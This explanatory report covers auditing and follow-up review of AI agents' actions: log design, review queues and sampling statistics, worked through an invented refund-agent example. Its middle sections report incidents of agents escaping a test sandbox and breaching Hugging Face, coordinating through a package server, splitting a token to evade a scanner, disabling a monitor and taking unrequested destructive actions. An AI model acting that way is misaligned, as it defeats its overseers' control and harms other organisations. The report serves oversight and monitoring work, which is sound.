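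*Lifecycle coverage* means that the log includes the surrounding steps, such as retries and approvals. The $80 record omits these steps. Suppose the agent first proposed a $300 credit, a hard control held it, and the agent then proposed $80. The record would look like that of any other small credit. The retailer should add a session number and a list of earlier attempts, including held ones.

*Policy checkability* means that the record is enough to determine whether the action complied with a given rule. If the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the answer is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. For instance, a monthly limit per account is checkable only if the record of every credit includes the account number and the amount. The condition covers only rules that a program can test, so the reviewer judges questions such as whether the customer lied.

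*Responsibility attribution* means the auditor can trace the action back through every system involved to the person who asked for it. The $80 record identifies the agent and the customer's account, which is enough while one agent does all the work. If that agent delegated the decision to another, the record would have to identify both agents.

*Evidence integrity* means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. This depends on how the retailer stores the record, not on its fields.

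Judging by the paper's measurements, such records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call, tests it and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It can allow, block or escalate a call, but it cannot permit one with a warning.

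The paper's evidence that current agents are hard to audit is weaker. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, but these were weaknesses such as unchecked inputs, not missing log fields. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another agent with a later version of the tool, automated triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, which is a reason to be cautious about the earlier total of 617. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited a working system.

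### A shorter record for cleared actions

Every cleared credit needs a record too, because staff need to review a random sample of them and can draw one only from a complete list.

The retailer needs these records to sample its cleared credits, even though there are so many of them. Open Policy Agent lets administrators discard log entries by rule, and one of its examples discards every request that a particular policy allowed. A similar rule at the retailer would discard the records of its cleared credits.

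The record of a cleared credit can be shorter. Kubernetes logging levels offer a rough model. The most basic level logs only who made a request, when and to which resource. The next adds the content of the request, and a further level adds the response. The most basic level would be too little for refunds because it would omit the amount. The record of a cleared credit needs the action and its arguments, the versions, any score, the result, the end of the undo window and the three sampling fields. Staff can later use the scores to work out how many more warnings a lower threshold would have produced.

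Most of the saving comes from leaving out the copied evidence, but a reviewer will need that evidence for the few cleared credits in the sample. One solution is to make the random draw during the check and store the full evidence only for the selected credits. The agent should not be able to see the result, because it could behave differently if it knew that someone would review the credit.

### Grouping repeated warnings

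The same warning may recur many times, for example because one customer keeps reporting missing parcels. If 12 credits trigger the same warning, showing a reviewer 12 separate entries wastes time and can hide the pattern, but replacing them with one entry leaves 11 credits out of the count. The system should keep all 12 records, give them a shared group number and show the reviewer one line with the count, dates and total amount. Google Cloud displays a rule's violations in a similar way, with a total beside the individual entries.

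Grouping affects the inclusion probability. Suppose the retailer selects a fifth of all groups. Each credit in a group of 12 has a 0.20 probability of being reviewed if the reviewer examines every credit in a selected group, but about 0.017 (0.20 ÷ 12) if the reviewer picks one at random. The records have to show which method the staff used.

A group also needs to keep the date on which each undo window ends, so that a new warning does not restart the clock, as it did with the Carer's Allowance alerts. A credit that breaks two rules should have a single record that lists both, or the retailer will count it twice. Bhadane and colleagues handle this by logging the outcome of every applicable rule under one decision.

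### What to do when logging fails

A system can lose records without anyone noticing. When Kubernetes sends its log to another server, it buffers up to 10,000 entries by default and drops entries if the buffer overflows. In a stricter mode, a request fails if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival. Open Policy Agent retries failed uploads, but drops entries that exceed a rate limit if an administrator has set one.

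*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* discusses the same choice for when the policy check itself fails. The organisation can block all actions or let agents continue unchecked, and the paper describes blocking as the only acceptable default where regulation requires the check. If only logging fails, the choice can depend on the type of action. The retailer permits a warned credit only because a record will let someone review it, so the system should hold the credit if it cannot write the record.

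This would delay few customers in the invented example. If credits arrive evenly over a 30-day month, about three warned credits would arrive during an hour without logging. Holding the cleared ones as well would delay about 66 more customers, so the retailer might let those through and store their records locally until the log recovers. It should also count any records it loses, because its estimates would not cover those credits. Kubernetes counts entries lost to export errors in this way.

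The system should write the record before the credit runs and add the result afterwards, so that a crash in between doesn't leave a credit unrecorded. If an entry has no result, the credit may or may not have gone through, and retrying it could pay the customer twice. Bhadane and colleagues mark these actions as pending and attach a unique key so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat.

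### Protecting the record and the people in it

An agent that can edit files might alter its own log, and so might an employee who wants to hide a mistake. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recompute the chain, so level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. The system has to sign each entry when writing it, because a later signature cannot rule out earlier changes. For the same reason, the result of the credit and the reviewer's verdict should be new entries linked to the original, not edits to it.

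Detailed records also create a privacy risk. The $80 record contains a customer's message and purchase history. The retailer would store about 49,500 records a month, most of them about customers whose credits raised no doubt. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests storing the data in two tiers. Many people could see the basic facts about each decision, but only investigators could open the content, which the organisation would keep under stricter rules. Open Policy Agent can erase or mask chosen fields, such as passwords, before uploading an entry, and it lists the affected fields so readers know something is missing.

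Erasing too much defeats the purpose of the record, because a missing field can make a rule undecidable. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping these fields conflicts with data-protection principles, but they do not resolve the conflict. Deleting a customer's message from an entry in a hash chain would also look like tampering. The retailer can avoid this by storing the message elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting the message leaves the chain intact. It could then delete the message once the undo window and any review have ended, unless the law requires it to keep the logs longer.

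## How a warning record becomes a follow-up review

In the invented refund example, the agent issues 2,000 credits with warnings each month, and staff can review 600 of them. The retailer therefore needs a procedure for choosing which records to examine and for finishing each review while staff can still cancel the credit.

### From record to result

The steps below follow record W-20417, the invented $80 credit of 3 March for a parcel that the carrier had marked as delivered.

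1. Classify the record. Software separates rule violations from faults in the check itself, such as a failed lookup, and sends the faults to the engineer who maintains the rule. It sorts the violations by rule and by how much harm an error could do. W-20417 is an ordinary violation of the missing-parcel rule.
2. Select it. The retailer might always review certain credits, such as those to an account with an earlier reversal, and draw a fifth of the others at random. Repeated warnings about one account go to a reviewer as a group. W-20417 comes up in the random draw.
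3. Assign an owner. One named person is responsible for the review, and a named deputy takes over if that person is away.
4. Set a deadline inside the undo window. The retailer can cancel W-20417 until 10:42 on 17 March. On the first day the parcel has had no time to turn up, and on the last day there is no time to sort out a problem. The retailer sets the deadline at 10 March.
5. Gather the evidence. The reviewer reads the stored evidence first and then looks up what has changed, such as the carrier's current status for the parcel.
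6. Judge. The reviewer decides whether the credit was right, given everything now known, and separately whether the warning was reasonable, given what the check could see on 3 March.
7. Act. If the credit was wrong, the reviewer cancels it. This requires permission to cancel credits, because a reviewer who has to ask another department may lose days.
8. Close. The reviewer enters the result, the reason and the date. The review stays open until any action it requires has taken effect.

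If the carrier has since corrected its records in the customer's favour, the reviewer marks the credit as correct and the warning as reasonable.

Software can help with several of these steps. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that checks agents' proposed actions against a company's rules and sends doubtful ones to a queue with accountable reviewers. When the program rejects a piece of evidence, it records whether the item was outdated, unsigned, from a weak source or in conflict with another. A reviewer who knows that an approval was out of date can ask for a current one instead of starting again. The program holds actions until someone has reviewed them, but the same notes would be just as useful in a review held after an action has gone ahead.

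### The possible results

| Result | Meaning | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The full evidence supports the credit | The reviewer closes the case without contacting the customer |
| Error reversed | The credit was wrong and the retailer cancelled it in time | Staff tell the customer how to object, and search for other credits with the same cause |
| Error past reversal | The credit was wrong, but it is too late to cancel it | Staff record the loss, search for similar credits, and consider holding such credits in future |
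| Evidence insufficient | The reviewer cannot tell | The reviewer makes one more attempt before the undo window closes, and an engineer adds any missing field to the record |
| Rule at fault | A faulty rule, threshold or input caused the warning | An engineer corrects it and rechecks the other records it affected |

"Rule at fault" describes the check, so the reviewer records it in addition to a verdict on the credit. A correct credit does not show that the rule was at fault. In the invented example, most of the credits permitted with a warning are correct, but the warnings are still informative.

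Undecided cases should not count as correct, because that would reward the retailer for keeping poor records. If 400 reviews find 32 errors and leave 20 cases undecided, the error rate, counting only errors that reviewers could have recognised, is between 8% and 13%.

### A prompt review with the wrong outcome

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet.

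People had already reviewed a warning about this test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and also found that agents were using a software package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

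Agents had gained administrator rights on that server the day before. On 4 July the server failed under their activity, and a second investigation found the compromise. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses removed, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw, and by 13 July they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

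The responders had found the message board, so inattention does not explain the decision of 27 June. They may have regarded the scanning as normal because the test was about hacking. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. There seems to have been no agreed rule requiring the responders to escalate the question, and OpenAI is now writing one. It will define which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part. It will also set out who can pause the activity and who can approve a restart. An organisation that permits actions with a warning needs to make the same decisions before the first review, because a reviewer with a plausible innocent explanation will otherwise tend to let the activity continue.

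### What happens if every warning joins the queue

The refund agent issues about 67 warned credits a day, and staff can review 20. If every warned credit joins the queue, the queue grows by about 47 a day. If staff start with an empty queue and always review the oldest credit first, a credit issued on day *t* reaches a reviewer on day *t* × 2,000 ÷ 600, or about 3.3*t*.

| Day issued (invented example) | Day reviewed | Wait |
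|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 7 days |
| 6 | 20 | 14 days |
| 9 | 30 | 21 days |
| 30 | 100 | 70 days |

Every credit issued after day 6 reaches a reviewer too late to be cancelled. This is hard to notice on day 6, because the credits then under review are only about four days old. The queue length shows the problem earlier. Once 280 credits, or 14 days' work, are waiting, the next one will miss its undo window. From day 20 onwards, staff are as busy as before but review only credits they can no longer cancel.

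Reviewing warned credits also loses money if more than about 13% of reviews are late. A timely review costs $5 and recovers $5.76 on average (a 10% chance of an error, an 80% chance of recognising it and $72 saved when it is recognised). A late review costs the same but recovers nothing. In the first month of the full queue, 400 of the 600 reviews are timely, so the reviews cost $3,000 and recover $2,304. In the second month, they recover nothing.

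A random draw when each credit is issued keeps its chance of review from depending on when it arrives. Reviewing the newest credits first would keep the reviews timely, but dishonest customers might learn which hours are safe. Selecting a fifth of warned credits produces about 13 reviews a day, which leaves capacity for busy days and for checking cleared credits. The other 1,600 warned credits never enter the queue and are recorded as not selected.

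### When a review misses its deadline

If W-20417 is still open on 10 March, the system should alert the deputy and move the case to the front of the queue. That leaves a week to cancel the credit. If the case is still open when the undo window closes on 17 March, someone should still review it and mark it as late. The system should not delete the case or restart its deadline. Late cases may be the difficult ones, so dropping them could distort the estimated error rate.

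The organisation also has to decide what happens to the action if nobody has reached a verdict in time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company receives one of the most serious alerts about its own models, it expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

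If nobody reviews a selected credit in time, the refund agent's default should be to let it stand. Cancelling all such credits would save $72 on one in ten, or $7.20 per credit on average, but would take money from the nine customers in ten who were entitled to it. This would be worthwhile only if each wrongful cancellation cost the retailer less than $8, which is unlikely when the customer loses $80. The default for a test is the opposite, to pause it, because a mistaken pause mainly wastes time and computing power, whereas letting an escaped agent continue could harm other companies.

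### Review by a model, then by a person

A second AI model can examine every warned action and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it passes on 85% of the wrong credits and 20% of the correct ones. People would then receive 170 wrong credits and 360 correct ones a month. They could review all 530 within their limit of 600 reviews, and would recognise 136 errors. If they instead spent all 600 reviews on randomly chosen warned credits, they would recognise 48.

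The gain depends on the model raising few false alarms. If it sent reviewers 40% of the correct credits, they would receive 890 cases a month, and the queue would start growing again. The model would also clear 30 wrong credits, which no person would see unless the retailer reviewed some of the cleared credits.

OpenAI applies this approach to its own agents. Before July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on coding agents that its staff used and less on research work such as the hacking test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate problem with a model that could work alone for long periods. After a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected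 the whole token. A check on single actions can miss such a sequence. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. The user then examines the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

The user knows the task and can review an alert quickly. But they also want the task finished, so an organisation might prefer a different reviewer for serious alerts.

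In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing than the last. The company aims to alert people within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the activity, which excludes any delay before detection. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so the total computing used for monitoring is unknown.

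By late October the system had four automated layers followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the early layers. The first consists of detectors, which OpenAI set to catch as much as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence.

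The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI also sends a reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the detectors clear, NDTV Profit reports. This is a form of assurance sampling, since each problem in the sample represents about 20 in all the cleared activity. However, problems that both the detectors and the reviewer model miss remain hidden. Internal Codex use and the most advanced training runs skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewer model.

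### Evidence from OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test was easy in one respect, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident. It also measured only detection. On 27 June, people received an alert and let the agents continue, and a replay cannot show whether people would decide differently now.

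A new incident in September was a better test. During training, a model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. But according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune. A prompt, correct verdict is of little use if the reviewer cannot stop the activity, so an organisation should test whether reviewers can act on an alert as well as whether the alert works. The retailer could do this by issuing credits to a test account and cancelling them.

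A lack of alerts can also be misleading. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that agents switched off one of OpenAI's internal monitors. A monitor that stops reporting should therefore trigger an alert.

### Grading severity

Reviewers need a severity scale to decide which cases are urgent, and examples help them apply it consistently. Anthropic had a model regrade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 was a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Level 7 was harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database. Level 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

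The model also graded how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting a database does the same damage whether or not the user asked for it, but only an unrequested deletion suggests that the agent exceeded its instructions.

A scale also needs a rule for near misses. In a replay OpenAI ran after improving its safeguards, it judged all the remaining missed actions to be low severity. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It timed out before it ran, so it caused no damage, but the same decision could be harmful another time. Recording actual and potential harm separately would keep such cases visible.

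Anthropic found serious unrequested harm (level 7 or above) in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, and the gap held at every severity level. But all these sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the company's safety systems had already flagged them. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how common serious harm is across all sessions, or even to tell which mode has more of it. The invented figures below have the same two percentages.

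| Invented figures | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 120 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.12% |

Here auto mode has a smaller share of harmful sessions among those flagged, but almost twice as many harmful sessions overall. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, auto mode would have had fewer harmful ones. Unflagged harmful sessions could change the result again. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to count the flagged sessions in each mode and grade a random sample of the unflagged ones.

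### Do reviewers keep paying attention?

Follow-up reviewers may be no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The reviewers are not in the middle of another task and can spend several minutes on a case, but like the testers, they see mostly harmless actions. In the invented example, someone who reviews 200 cleared credits a month will come across an error less than once a month on average.

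The reviews quickly lose their financial value if reviewers become less attentive. In the example, reviewers must recognise about 69% of the errors in warned credits to recover the cost of the reviews. If they recognised errors at the testers' rate, each $5 review would recover about $0.98.

One remedy is to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers find. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study served the same purpose. The retailer could add 50 fictitious credits a month, at a cost of $250 in reviewing time, and leave them out of its error estimates. If reviewers found 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their recognition rate would run from about 67% to 89%, so the true rate could still be below the 69% they need. If they kept finding 80%, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85% after four months. The planted cases have to be realistic, or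 reviewers will learn to spot them without getting better at finding real errors.

A follow-up review can also hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, who might otherwise just agree with it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did this when testing their program on 150 constructed scenarios about European and Austrian rules. Two people labelled the scenarios separately, without seeing each other's answers, the researchers' provisional labels or the program's decisions. They agreed with each other on every scenario but disagreed with 30 of the provisional labels. In all 30, the researchers had been more cautious, calling for a review where both people would simply have allowed the action. The study had no comparison group that could see the provisional labels, so it does not show how much the blinding mattered.

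A second review of every case would be too expensive for the retailer. About 2% of the warned credits that a first reviewer passes are still wrong. Even if a second reviewer recognised 80% of those, each $5 review would recover only about $1.25 on average. Repeating about 40 reviews a month would be enough to reveal large disagreements between reviewers. If a model has examined the case first, the human reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the model's reasons. This would be unwise for an urgent security alert, where those reasons could save time.

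The retailer could also limit how many cases each person reviews. Anthropic's testers missed more as a session went on, which suggests that reviewers do worse in long runs. The retailer can't directly apply the testers' rate of decline, because their prompts interrupted a coding task and took little time to answer. If the retailer spreads its planted errors through the day, it can see when its own reviewers start missing more of them and set the limit accordingly.

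These remedies are plausible, but neither study tested whether they improve follow-up reviews. Planting errors is the best place to start because it also measures whether the other changes work.

### Measuring the load

To guard against approval fatigue, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose monitoring the false-review rate (how often acceptable actions go to review), the time cases spend in the queue, reviewer workload and the recurring reasons for escalation. Of these, they measured only the false-review rate.

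The program sent 50 of the 150 scenarios to review, including 30 in which both people would have allowed the action. Its rate of 0.20 divides those 30 by all 150 scenarios, which makes the burden look smaller than it was, since 60% of the review queue was unnecessary. A language model tested on the same scenarios sent only one acceptable action to review, but it also sent three that should have been refused. The two people never disagreed, so real cases are probably less clear-cut than these.

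Assurance sampling picks actions at random, so a high share of "correct" results is expected and does not indicate a fault in the selection. That share is more useful to the retailer as a measure of each rule. If a rule's warnings almost always turn out to be harmless, the retailer can narrow the rule.

The average waiting time can look acceptable even when a review queue is failing. In the invented case where every warning joined the queue, reviews completed by day 20 had waited an average of seven days, half the undo window, but every review after that came too late to undo the action. The retailer should instead track the age of the oldest open case and the share of reviews that miss their deadline.

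Counting the reasons for warnings can reduce the load. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 warnings come from one carrier that marks parcels as delivered when they reach its local depot. Correcting how the check reads that carrier's data would remove a fifth of the warnings without any extra reviews.

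## How many actions must be reviewed

A fixed sampling rate is simple to apply. OpenAI, for example, sends a reviewer model 5% of the activity that its detectors clear. But how much the reviews can reveal also depends on the number of actions in the group. Suppose 1% of the actions are errors. If the group has 200 actions, a 5% sample contains 10 of them and has about a 10% chance of including an error. If the group has 47,500 actions, like the cleared credits in the invented refund example, a 5% sample contains 2,375 and is almost certain to include an error, but reviewing it would take the retailer's staff about four months.

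The number of reviews matters much more than the percentage of actions reviewed, and the right number depends on what the organisation wants from them. It may want a good chance of finding an error, an upper limit on how many errors there could be if reviewers find none, or an estimate of the error rate.

### Finding at least one error

Let p be the share of actions that are errors. Each randomly chosen action has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so the chance that n reviews include no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To include at least one error with probability C, the organisation needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

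n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

If the error rate is 1%, the organisation needs 299 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one error (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). If the error rate is 0.1%, it needs 2,995, about ten times as many.

In the invented example, 29 reviews of warned credits would be enough, because 10% of those credits are wrong. Cleared credits have an error rate of 0.4%, so they would need 748 reviews, which is more than the staff can do in a month.

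Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same calculation to a different kind of review. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and development, such as a change to how a model is trained, in a meeting similar to an oral exam. The auditors would test whether these people understand the work, which AI may have mostly done, rather than whether the work is sound. The figures below give the number of audits needed to find at least one failure with a given probability.

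| Share of work that would fail | 50% probability | 90% probability | 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. If 25% of the work would fail, which is a very high rate, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the chance drops to about 16%. The table assumes that auditors choose work at random and that failures are independent, but the proposal lets auditors choose much of the work for its importance or signs of risk. Nobody has tried the audits yet.

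This calculation suits cases where a single error prompts action, as in the proposal, where one failed audit leads to closer scrutiny. It is less useful for the retailer's warned credits, because the retailer already expects some to be wrong and wants to know how many.

### When reviewers find no errors

Suppose, in the invented example, that staff review 200 randomly chosen cleared credits and find nothing wrong. The error rate could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, set the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solve for p:

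(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n random reviews find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, p, is about 3 ÷ n. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small. It works well for samples of more than 30. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For 200 credits the limit is 1.5%, or about 700 errors a month among the 47,500 cleared credits. The true number in the invented example is 190, a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a sample of 200 would contain no errors about 45% of the time, so a month with no errors in the sample is weak evidence that the cleared credits are correct.

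The 700 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number can be much lower. Drug companies face the same problem when patients later report side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance has the companies use the rule of three to assign these effects a frequency, which can make them look more common than they are.

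How much a clean result shows also depends on how carefully people looked for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, which puts an upper limit of 3% to 4% on the share it would flag. This does not limit the share that contain mistakes, because the check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. Human review of the same 100 conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model that graded the agent noted a suspected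 bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the check.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose staff review 400 of the 2,000 warned credits in the invented example and find 32 errors, or 8%. Another random sample of 400 would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation: if staff repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One good choice is the Wilson interval:

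[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of reviews and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 32 errors in 400 reviews, the interval runs from 5.7% to 11.1%. Across all 2,000 warned credits, that is roughly 115 to 220 errors that reviewers would recognise.

A more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly when errors are rare. If reviewers find none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the retailer can be certain every credit was right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did better, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval because the latter tends to be wider than necessary. An organisation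 that would rather overstate its uncertainty than understate it could still choose the exact interval.

Their simulations spread the true values evenly between 0 and 1, but the error rates of permitted actions are usually close to zero, which makes the familiar formula an even worse choice for reviews. Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result varies. Arawjo (2026) also ran simulations, and in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against using the bootstrap for samples of fewer than 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

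Even a correctly calculated interval can be too wide to be useful. If staff find one error in 200 cleared credits, the Wilson interval runs from 0.09% to 2.8%, or from about 42 to 1,320 errors a month. To plan a more precise estimate, the retailer can use n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e², where n is the number of reviews, p is the expected error rate and e is the margin of error it will accept. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 reviews. Estimating a rate of about 0.4% to within 0.1 points takes about 15,300, which would keep the staff busy for more than two years. Warned and cleared credits therefore need different sampling rates.

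These formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the group. If staff review a large part of it, the estimate is more precise because fewer credits remain unexamined. The *finite population correction* multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the size of the group. For 400 out of 2,000 warned credits, the factor is 0.89, and the interval of 5.7% to 11.1% narrows to about 5.9% to 10.7%. For 200 out of 47,500 cleared credits, the correction makes almost no difference.

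The correction also reduces the number of reviews needed to find an error. If 20 of 2,000 actions are errors, 277 reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 299 reviews in a very large group with the same 1% error rate. If one of 100 actions is an error, the original formula still gives 299, which is more than the number of actions. The correct number is 95, because each action reviewed adds one percentage point to the chance of finding the error.

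The correction applies only to questions about the credits already issued, such as how many of this month's were wrong. To estimate how often the agent will make mistakes in future, the retailer should use the wider interval.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who examines an error recognises it. If reviewers recognise only a share s of errors, the chance that a review finds one is p × s, which replaces p in the formula. With an error rate of 1% and 80% recognition, the required number of reviews rises from 299 to 373.

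| Error rate | Reviews needed if reviewers recognise every error | Reviews needed if they recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.4% | 748 | 935 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

*(All figures are for a 95% chance of recognising at least one error.)*

The upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample rises in the same way. If reviewers recognise 80% of errors, a clean sample of 200 cleared credits is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.9%, or almost 900 errors a month in the invented example.

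The recognition rate can easily be below 80%. Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers recognized problems at that rate, they would need to do 2,202 reviews instead of 299. Careful readers also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently examine the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and seven of their eight disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

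Reviewers can also mark a correct action as an error. The share of errors they recognise is their *sensitivity* (Se), and the share of correct actions they pass is their *specificity* (Sp). If p is the true error rate, the rate that reviewers report, q, is:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part comes from errors that reviewers recognise, and the second from false alarms. Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

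p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

If reviewers report 8% of warned credits as errors, recognise 80% of actual errors and never mark a correct credit as an error, the corrected error rate is 0.08 ÷ 0.8, or 10%. If they wrongly mark 2% of correct credits, the corrected rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.78, or 7.7%. A small change in specificity can therefore change the corrected rate considerably, and the retailer may not know the specificity to within two percentage points.

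The correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty in q. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected figure grows with the inverse square of this quantity, and that the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the correction makes the margin of error about 1.3 times as wide. At the testers' sensitivity of 13.6%, it would be at least seven times as wide. If Se + Sp − 1 is zero, reviewers flag correct and wrong actions at the same rate, so their reports contain no information about the error rate.

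Rare errors cause a different problem, because false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose reviewers of the retailer's cleared credits have 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. They would mark about 1.3% of the credits as errors, and three quarters of those would be false alarms. If they happened to mark only one in 200, the corrected rate would be −0.6%, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero, but a rate of zero obtained this way does not mean there are no errors.

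The correction also needs good data on the reviewers. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the test's specificity from only 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three relevant labels for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

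Sensitivity and specificity measured in one setting may not hold in another. In one of Fiedler's tests, the same AI judge had an Se + Sp − 1 of 0.09 when grading one model's biology answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Similarly, planting errors among warned credits may show little about how well reviewers recognise errors in cleared credits, where nothing prompts them to be suspicious.

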